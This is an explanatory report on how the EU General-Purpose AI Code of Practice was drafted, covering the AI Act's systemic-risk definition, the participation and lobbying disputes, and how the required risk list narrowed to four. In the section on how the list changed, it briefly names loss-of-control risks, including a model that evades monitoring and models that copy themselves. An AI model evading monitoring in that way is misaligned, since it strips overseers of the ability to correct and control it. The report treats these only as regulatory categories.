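# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted and how its list of systemic risks was settled

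## What the Code is and what the AI Act says about systemic risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. It gives developers a practical way to meet their duties under the EU's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the market. The Code has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first two are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security Chapter is relevant only to the few providers of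 the most advanced models.

The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, supervises these companies. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it has sole authority to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models and is also responsible for softer instruments such as codes of practice.

The Code's list of systemic risks is in its Safety and Security Chapter. The AI Act defines systemic risk and gives some examples but has no fixed list, so the drafters of the Code had to work from the definition and examples.

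### Which models carry the extra duties

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. This wording appears in *Article 51*, part of an online copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's guidelines use a rule of thumb that counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total is a rough measure of how much computing the training used.

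All providers of such models must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Some general-purpose models are classed as having "systemic risk", and their providers have further duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official consolidated text, a model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. It also belongs if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a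 hundred times the figure in the guidelines for a general-purpose model.

Article 52 (reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may then contest the presumption by arguing that the model's particular characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

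Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and one that becomes outdated. The expert chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter raised this in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the Chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They wrote that the 10^25 threshold may have suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed, but that estimates suggested hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and the Commission's overview of the obligations describes the figure as under review.

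These rules determine which providers have the extra duties, but not which risks they must look for. A model can cross the threshold on compute alone, before anyone has identified a harm it might cause.

### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk first requires that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, as Sayssa (2025) summarises in *Systemic risk*. The threshold therefore changes over time, and a capability that put a model at the frontier in 2025 may be commonplace a few years later. In an earlier set of questions and answers, the European Commission accordingly described systemic risks as risks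 of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. One of the main disputes over the Code was how closely the word "specific" limits systemic risks to those from frontier models, since much weaker models can also produce, for example, discriminatory text.

Next, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, which in practice means how many people and businesses depend on them, or from their negative effects. These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for the harm to happen before it treats the risk as systemic.

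The relevant effects are those on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is the widest part of the definition. It does not limit systemic risk to physical injury or catastrophes, so harm to privacy or elections could plausibly qualify.

Finally, the risk must be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A dangerous flaw in a model can turn up in every product that relies on it, which is part of the reason for regulating the model as well as the products.

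A risk must meet all of these conditions to count as systemic. A harm that threatens fundamental rights on a vast scale falls outside the definition if it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and so does a risk from a dangerous frontier capability if its effects cannot spread.

### What Recital 110 adds

Recitals are numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and explain the reasons for it. Courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles, but a recital does not create duties by itself. The AI Act's examples of systemic risk are in Recital 110, which Holistic AI, a company that sells compliance software, reproduces in *Recital 110*.

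The recital begins with broad examples: major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then turns to risks that "international approaches" had already identified:

- intentional misuse, and unintended problems of control that arise when a model does not follow human intent
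- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing or using weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
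- disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights
- a chain reaction from one event that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

The recital's examples of systemic risk are not exhaustive. According to the recital, these risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and they also depend on factors such as how reliable and fair the model is, how autonomously it acts, how the provider releases it, and whether someone can remove its guardrails.

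The Act therefore gave the drafters grounds for either a long list of systemic risks or a short one. People who wanted a long list could cite the recital, which mentions bias and disinformation in the same sentence as nuclear weapons, and the protected interests in the binding definition, Article 3(65). People who wanted a short list could cite the definition's opening clause, which sets a test about frontier capabilities that bias and disinformation do not obviously pass.

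### The duties in Article 55 and the job of a code

The provider of a model classed as having systemic risk has four further duties, which Holistic AI's *Article 55* gives in full. It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, though the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes a two-year grace period for models on the market by then.

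Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" but doesn't list them. Article 56 leaves that to codes of practice. Under the text in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, must aim to ensure that a code covers "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level", along with their sources where appropriate. A code should also cover measures for assessing and managing those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability. The often-quoted idea that a code should help to establish a "risk taxonomy" comes from the European Commission's *Recital 116*, and recitals have weaker legal standing than articles.

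Two other parts of Article 56 mattered in the argument over the list. The AI Office must encourage codes "taking into account international approaches", a phrase Recital 110 also uses to introduce its second set of examples. This gave the drafters a reason to look at what governments and companies outside the EU were already doing about AI risk. The article also directs the AI Office and the Board to ensure that a code takes due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including people affected by AI. Civil society groups could cite that sentence when asking that the Code cover more than the risks developers already tracked.

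The AI Act called for a code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Code came more than two months late. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write its own common rules for the Article 53 and 55 duties. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had to weigh them against the chance of binding rules.

### Safety frameworks

The Code manages systemic risk mainly through safety frameworks, which several AI developers already had in some form. A safety framework is a developer's written statement of which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. A hypothetical framework might state that if tests show a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until certain safeguards are in place.

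The Code's own version is the Safety and Security Framework. The Safety and Security Chapter requires a signatory (a developer that has signed the Code or one of its chapters) to describe in this document how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger, and the protections it would need at each tier. The signatory must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier its existing models have reached, state who inside the company is responsible for which risks, and explain how it will update the document. It must confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.

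The framework commits the developer to completing a cycle at least once before release. The developer identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the identification step. At that step, the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. A risk left out at this step gets no analysis, tier or safeguards, which is why the participants fought over such a short list.

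### What a signature does

Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. Under Article 55, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities start by assuming the provider complies. The Code's stated objectives, in the copy that the Future of Life Institute publishes, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

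Providers that sign the Code also commit to following it, and the benefits of signing depend on their doing so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, for providers that adhere to the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on monitoring that adherence. The Commission also offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in other ways, but it does not offer them immunity.

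Before the Code could have even this limited effect, the AI Office and the Board had to assess whether it was adequate, and the Commission and the Board have since confirmed that it is. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, has changed the procedure for future assessments. In the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the Commission makes the assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

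Providers that do not sign have the same duties under the Act, but they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" and work out for themselves what counts as adequate. A company can also sign part of the Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations. DLA Piper stresses that the Code is not meant to create new obligations or extend existing ones. Signatories therefore have to address the four named risks because they committed to, while other providers of models with systemic risk answer directly to Article 55 and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Commission will probably still consider the Code's list when it judges an alternative, since it has already found the Code adequate.

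In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes the powers the AI Office has had since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand information, seek access to a model for evaluations, require risk mitigation, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), €15 million if that is higher. The Office treats technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if those are not sufficient.

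When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it gave examples of the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. It named the Code's four risks and added a fifth, threats to fundamental rights, which the Code does not require every signatory to assess.

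## How the Code was drafted and who could influence it

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice but doesn't specify how to write them. The AI Office devised its own procedure and published it on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. Independent experts would write the text, companies and civil society groups would comment on successive drafts, and the process would take nine months.

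### From the call to the published Code

The procedure came with a call for participants, which gave organisations and individual experts until 25 August to apply for a place in the Plenary, the AI Office's name for the full body of participants. Alongside the call, the AI Office consulted all interested parties on what the Code should contain. Respondents had seven weeks, until 18 September, according to the form that the digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024) published with its contribution. The consultation drew 427 submissions, according to the chairs in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the AI Office planned to base the first draft on them.

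The EU AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set separate conditions for each type of participant in the Plenary. Developers had to operate in the EU or show genuine steps towards doing so. Academics and expert organisations needed relevant expertise but no EU presence. Civil society groups had to be present in the EU, have a legitimate interest in the Code, and represent the people it would affect. An American company that planned to launch in Europe could therefore join as a developer, while an American campaign group without a European office would have had to qualify on its expertise. The AI Office paid neither participants nor chairs.

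Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off Plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission later put the total over the whole process at more than 1,400 participants. The chairs published three drafts, and participants could comment in writing on each one for a limited time:

| Stage | Opened | Closed | Length | Written submissions |
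|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 7 weeks | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 2 weeks | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | just under 4 weeks | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | no separate figure |

The call had promised two weeks for written comments. The later windows were longer, although the second ran over Christmas and New Year. In a closing letter, which the picture industry association CEPIC hosts, the AI Office counted more than 1,600 feedback responses across the three drafts. That total is hard to reconcile with the table, because the first two drafts drew only 690 submissions. The AI Office may have counted several forms from the same participant separately.

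The schedule slipped in early 2025. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists the week of 17 February as the target for the third draft. That draft came out about three weeks late, less than two months before the Act's 2 May deadline for a finished Code. The chairs missed that deadline too, and the final text appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

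More than three months passed between the end of the last comment window and publication, longer than any gap between drafts. The plan had no fourth survey, so most participants had no further chance to respond in writing before the text became final. The law firm Taylor Wessing does list a workshop for developers, a meeting of the AI Board and a joint closing event between 30 June and 3 July 2025.

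On 17 July, a week after the Code was published, the AI Office asked developers to sign it and said it would list the signatories on 1 August, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board still had to confirm that the Code was adequate. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* dates their approval to August 2025, which would mean that the AI Office invited companies to sign before the Code was approved.

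### The chairs and their working groups

The AI Office divided the Plenary into four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. Thirteen experts led them:

| Working group | Subject | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
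| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Risk management and governance inside the developer | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 worked on what became the Safety and Security Chapter. Working Group 2 mattered most for the list of systemic risks, because its job under the call was to work out the "risk taxonomy", the classification of risks that developers would have to look for. The call specified that the group would work from a proposal by the AI Office, so the Commission's staff had a say in the list before any participant commented on a draft.

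Samwald, the chair of Working Group 2, is an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna who works on AI in science and medicine. Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where she studied standards for frontier AI, and had worked on algorithmic bias during her doctorate. Zacherl had helped build the technical research team at the UK AI Safety Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, and had previously worked at Google's AI lab DeepMind.

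The other two groups on systemic risk had better-known leaders. Bengio won the Turing Award in 2018 for his work on deep learning. His vice-chair Privitera was the lead writer of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and Rajkumar co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute as an adviser in the British government. Schaake spent ten years as a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) before moving to Stanford. Anderljung researches the regulation of frontier AI, and Reuel was a doctoral student at Stanford working on technical AI governance.

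Several of these people had spent years working on the dangers of the most advanced models, and two had helped to set up a government institute that tests for them. They would have known the "international approaches" that the drafters were meant to take into account under Article 56. Their backgrounds may have made them more receptive to a list built around frontier capabilities, but this is a guess, and Ziosi's earlier work on bias is some evidence against it.

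The AI Office chose all thirteen from volunteers who answered the call. It looked for subject expertise, independence, and the ability to run a large, complicated consultation. According to the chairs, it also selected for gender and geographic diversity. The independence rule barred anyone with a financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. Applicants had to declare direct and indirect interests and undertake to act in the public interest. The rule covered only current interests, so it did not exclude people like Zacherl, who had once worked for a developer.

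Three MEPs questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the people who would lead the groups, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, argued in IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the group was "academically skewed" and might give too little weight to how companies build and operate models.

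### How a comment could reach the text

Under the AI Office's procedure, the chairs drafted the Code, combining participants' submissions into each new version. The final Code was supposed to reflect those submissions "as far as possible" while still implementing the law convincingly. The AI Office asked participants to look for common ground and mentioned consensus as a goal, but the procedure included no vote on the text. The closest thing to a vote came at the closing Plenary, where developers could say whether they expected to use the Code.

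Most participants could influence the Code mainly through the survey that accompanied each draft. The form for the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), allowed one response per organisation, so an organisation with people in several working groups had to merge their views. Respondents rated each measure on a four-point scale, from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly as it was, and could explain their rating and suggest improvements.

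The form allowed 2,000 characters for each of those explanations on transparency and copyright, but only 500, or roughly eighty words, on the taxonomy of systemic risks. Within that limit, the AI Office asked what makes a risk systemic, which risks the chairs should add to the main list first, and how the list should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Respondents with longer arguments could upload supporting documents at the end. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, sent its comments on the first draft as two separate documents, and its first point was about the taxonomy.

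The working groups also met online after each draft. According to the European Commission, participants in the November 2024 round gave spoken feedback, put questions to the chairs and answered the chairs' questions in live polls. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by two campaign groups, describes such meetings as much more restrictive. Participants had to submit questions beforehand on the platform Slido, where others could vote them up, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. They sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had received the document to be discussed. The two accounts are compatible, because a few people could speak at each meeting but most of the hundreds of participants could not.

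Scheduling further reduced the value of the meetings. Samwald's Working Group 2 discussed the second draft on the afternoon of 15 January 2025, the day written comments closed, so participants had almost no time to use what they learned there in a submission.

The AI Office also invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to them. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) gives its purpose as letting developers "discuss directly" with the chairs, who would ask questions based on the companies' consultation submissions. The Chatham House rule applied, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to give every Plenary participant high-level minutes.

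Later rounds followed the same pattern. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the late March 2025 workshops as the fourth in its timeline, so the one around the start of July would be at least the fifth. For the second draft, the chairs planned to meet the developers in the week of 20 January, after the deadline for everyone's written comments.

Civil society groups had no workshops of their own until the spring. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned workshops for civil society and for downstream companies, which build products on other firms' models. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression organisation Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was only one for civil society, "at the end", and that the organisers said only minor changes were still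 possible.

The chairs also met member states and the European Parliament. They presented the first draft to the AI Board's group on general-purpose AI on 27 November 2024, to the full Board on 10 December, and to a joint working group of two parliamentary committees the next day. Member states had more influence than ordinary participants because their representatives on the Board would help decide whether the finished Code was adequate. Companies knew this. Corporate Europe Observatory saw confidential papers on the Code that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states, and both papers used identical wording to ask the drafters to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk. The third draft made it optional. The identical wording shows that the companies coordinated their request, but not that the request caused the change, since the chairs may have had their own reasons.

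Foreign governments could lobby from outside the drafting process. In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code (Euronews, 2025).

The AI Office had the most constant access to the chairs. It proposed the taxonomy, ran the meetings, and published questions and answers on how it interpreted the AI Act, which it updated alongside the third draft. The chairs relied on this guidance. They wrote the third draft assuming that only a small number of models and companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and cited information from the AI Office as seeming to confirm this.

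The AI Office also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). The call had described such contractors as providing logistical and administrative help, including "consolidating inputs". People who dealt with the contractors told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafting. If so, a comment could pass through a contractor's summary before a chair read it.

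### The dispute over access

Developers and campaigners both complained that the procedure favoured the other side.

Developers' complaint was that they were outnumbered. Padova and Thess calculated in November 2024 that model developers made up only around 4% of participants, although the Code was written for them. They pointed out that under the AI Act the AI Office may invite developers to help draw up a code, while other stakeholders "may support the process". They also argued that developers know the technology best, and that a code detached from technical reality would attract few signatures. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google made a similar complaint to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers.

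The 4% figure is plausible as a share of the roughly 1,000 people and organisations in the Plenary. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that nearly 400 organisations won approval to take part, and that fifteen American companies made up almost half of the list for the developer workshops. That implies a little over thirty developers, or about 8% of the organisations. Both percentages matter less because participants did not vote, so a small group with good access to the chairs could have more influence than a large group without it. The lawyers' point about the wording of the Act is better founded, but it supports giving developers a distinct role, which they had in the workshops.

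At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, and the campaign group LobbyControl argued that the large technology companies had "structural advantages" throughout the process. They objected to the developer workshops, which other participants could not attend, and their sources said that the AI Office never distributed the promised minutes. Civil society organisations also often had only one or two people to follow the entire process, while a large company could send a team. Reporters without Borders, which had been pressing for the Code to address AI-generated propaganda and false information, walked out.

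Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission later denied that technology companies had more access than others. Taken literally, the denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe the developer workshops as additional to the Plenary. The claim about the minutes is less certain because it rests on unnamed sources, and the AI Office had not replied to the investigators by the time they published.

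Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, however, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society although the Act did not require it and gave developers direct contact with the chairs in return. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had contributed since September 2024, welcomed the openness of the process in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025). Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found civil society divided, with some groups objecting to privileged access for American companies and others praising the drafting as inclusive but finding it too fast and too technical to follow.

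The complaint grew sharper as the Code neared completion. In the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued on 30 June 2025 that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access at the very end of the process. Other participants had no open comment window in that period, so the accusation is serious if correct, though it comes from two critics of the companies' position.

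Developers also had influence outside the meetings, because the Code is voluntary and the Commission wanted the largest companies to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory expected the chairs not to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". A digital rights group responding to a survey could make no such threat. This imbalance seems to me the campaigners' best argument, and equal numbers of workshops would not have corrected it.

 

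The consultants' ties to large technology companies were also disputed. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and it received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while working for the AI Office. Accenture, which has partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying corporate members of CEPS. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, thought that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

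In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules, and that its own tender conditions ruled out conflicts of interest. Seven months earlier Padova and Thess, who were arguing for more influence for developers, had raised the related concern that consultancies might screen participants' comments and draw conclusions from them.

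The Ombudsman has since opened three inquiries into related subjects, none of them about the consultants. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* describes one on technical standards for AI, which began in September 2025 after another complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists the other two, on the use of AI to assess funding bids and on possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code.

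### Who submitted what

Outsiders can see only part of what respondents argued in the surveys. The AI Office told respondents to the first survey that it would keep their answers confidential, and there appears to be no public archive of the responses. Some organisations published their own. CDT published its response to the first draft. BEUC, the app developers' association ACT (2025) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that took part in Working Groups 1, 2 and 4, published their responses to the third. These organisations wanted an audience, so the published responses probably over-represent campaigners and trade associations. AI developers' positions are known mostly from public statements and from the lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

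Even participants had trouble finding out who else was involved. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

Because the 336 responses to the second draft are confidential, outsiders cannot count how many asked for a given risk to move up or down the list. The chairs wrote in the third draft that feedback had led to "substantial changes", but they did not connect any particular change to a submission in their opening statement.

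## How the list of risks changed from draft to draft

The chairs explained their changes more in the body of the drafts than in their opening statements. Under many of the measures in the second and third drafts, they added a short note on what they had changed since the previous version and sometimes why. These notes explain most of the larger changes to the list of risks up to March 2025. The final text has no such notes, so the reasons for the last round of changes mostly have to be inferred.

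The list went from six risks to four. The chairs merged one risk into another, moved one off the required list, and added none. Every signatory would have to treat the risks labelled "selected" or "specified" in the table as systemic, but would only have to consider those labelled "additional".

| Risk | First draft (14 November 2024) | Second draft (19 December 2024) | Third draft (11 March 2025) | Final text (10 July 2025) |
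|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Listed | Selected | Selected | Specified |
| Loss of control | Listed | Selected, as "loss of human oversight" | Selected | Specified |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Selected | Selected | Specified |
| Manipulation | Listed, as "persuasion and manipulation" | Selected, as "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Selected, as "harmful manipulation" | Specified, as "harmful manipulation" |
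| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Selected | Additional | Example only |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Additional | Additional | Example only |

### Six risks in the first draft

The chairs described each of the first six risks in only a line or two. Cyber offence meant offensive capabilities such as exploiting security vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and loss of control concerned powerful autonomous models that people cannot contain. Discrimination counted only if it was both large-scale and illegal, according to another law firm, Akin, in *EU AI Act in Action*.

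Automated AI research had its own entry. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code*, the concern was that using models to do AI research could greatly increase the pace of development and lead to "unpredictable developments". The entry on persuasion and manipulation was much broader than anything in the later drafts. It covered election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which presumably refers to people getting the same simplified answers from a few models. It also covered large-scale disinformation and misinformation, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

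The chairs didn't treat the list of six risks as complete. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* gives public health as an example of another area where systemic risks might arise, and Perkins Coie's summary adds fundamental rights, environmental resources, economic stability and human agency.

The survey on this draft asked respondents what to add to the list and left open how to treat AI-generated sexual abuse material, but it did not ask which risks to remove. Respondents could suggest removals in a comment box, but the EU AI Office asked for one rating of the whole list, not of each risk. Even a reader with access to the responses could therefore not count how many respondents were for or against listing discrimination, and would find only very short comments.

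### Two lists in the second draft

Five weeks later, the chairs split the risks into two lists in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The five risks they selected were cyber offence, CBRN risks, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, and loss of human oversight.

The additional risks came in three groups. The first covered infrastructure and reliability, such as major accidents, malfunctioning models, and "single points of failures" when a whole system relies on a few models. The second covered fundamental rights, including privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The last covered any other large-scale harm, for example to democratic processes, economic stability, the environment or animals.

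Signatories' duties for a risk depended on which list it was on. They had to treat every selected risk as systemic, and for each systemic risk they identified, they had to define risk tiers, including at least one at which the risk would be unacceptable. For an additional risk, they had to consider whether it was systemic for their model, and if they concluded that it was not, they had no further duties for it.

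In their note, the chairs described the selected risks as the "immediate basis" for risk identification. They wanted to leave signatories "significant flexibility" to identify other risks as they emerged or became "more defined and actionable". They also published the considerations they had used to choose the five, such as how quickly a harm could spread and whether a developer could assess it.

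#### What happened to automated AI research

The same note contains the most likely explanation for why the chairs dropped automated AI research as a separate risk. They wrote that they had clarified that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but that signatories should consider them when analysing risks. Automated AI research is a capability, as persuasion is, and the harm depends on what follows from it. The chairs made it an example under loss of human oversight and added it to the list of capabilities that signatories had to take into account in their risk analysis. They did not explicitly connect this change to their general remark about capabilities.

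Automated AI research has stayed in both places since. Merging it into loss of human oversight had a drawback, because it no longer needed its own tiers, as a selected risk would, and could share tiers with quite different problems, such as a model that evades monitoring. The emphasis also shifted from the speed of AI development in the first draft, which could become dangerous even if people remained in charge of every model, to whether people remain in charge. A model that made its developer's research ten times faster under close supervision would therefore fit the first draft's entry better than the final one.

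#### Discrimination, while it was still selected

The second draft covered discrimination more fully than any other version. The chairs defined it as risks from "model propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways, that cause large-scale illegal discrimination. In one of their two examples, many organisations use models to make important automated decisions about people. In the other, developers build many products on the same model, and its discriminatory patterns carry over into all of them.

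They also limited the category so that it did not cover intentional misuse or the lawful exercise of free expression or artistic and scientific freedom. Using a model to write racist propaganda would therefore fall outside it. That left a fairly specific problem, in which a widely used model treats people illegally without anyone intending it to.

#### A warning from the AI Office

The AI Office put its own box at the top of the section. It noted that the Code was supposed to identify systemic risks, but that "systemic risk" is a basic concept in the AI Act and must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. It wrote that some of the chairs' considerations and both lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in AI Office guidelines. That would have taken the lists out of the Code and made the Office responsible for them instead of the chairs. But the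 chairs kept the lists in an appendix to the third draft, and they are also in an appendix to the final Code.

### Discrimination moves off the required list

The third draft, which the European Commission published on 11 March 2025, kept four selected risks. It now listed "non-discrimination" among the additional risks, alongside freedom of expression, privacy, and child sexual abuse material and intimate images. A week later, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the selected list included neither discrimination nor privacy.

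The chairs gave two reasons in their note on the list, without mentioning discrimination by name. First, they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which is the opening condition of the Act's definition of systemic risk. Second, they wrote that some risks they had previously considered for selection were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They pointed to the Act's chapters on AI systems (the finished products built on models) and to three other EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation, which protects personal data; the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and other intermediaries; and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest digital companies. Discrimination was the only one of the five selected risks that the chairs removed, so the explanation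 must apply to it.

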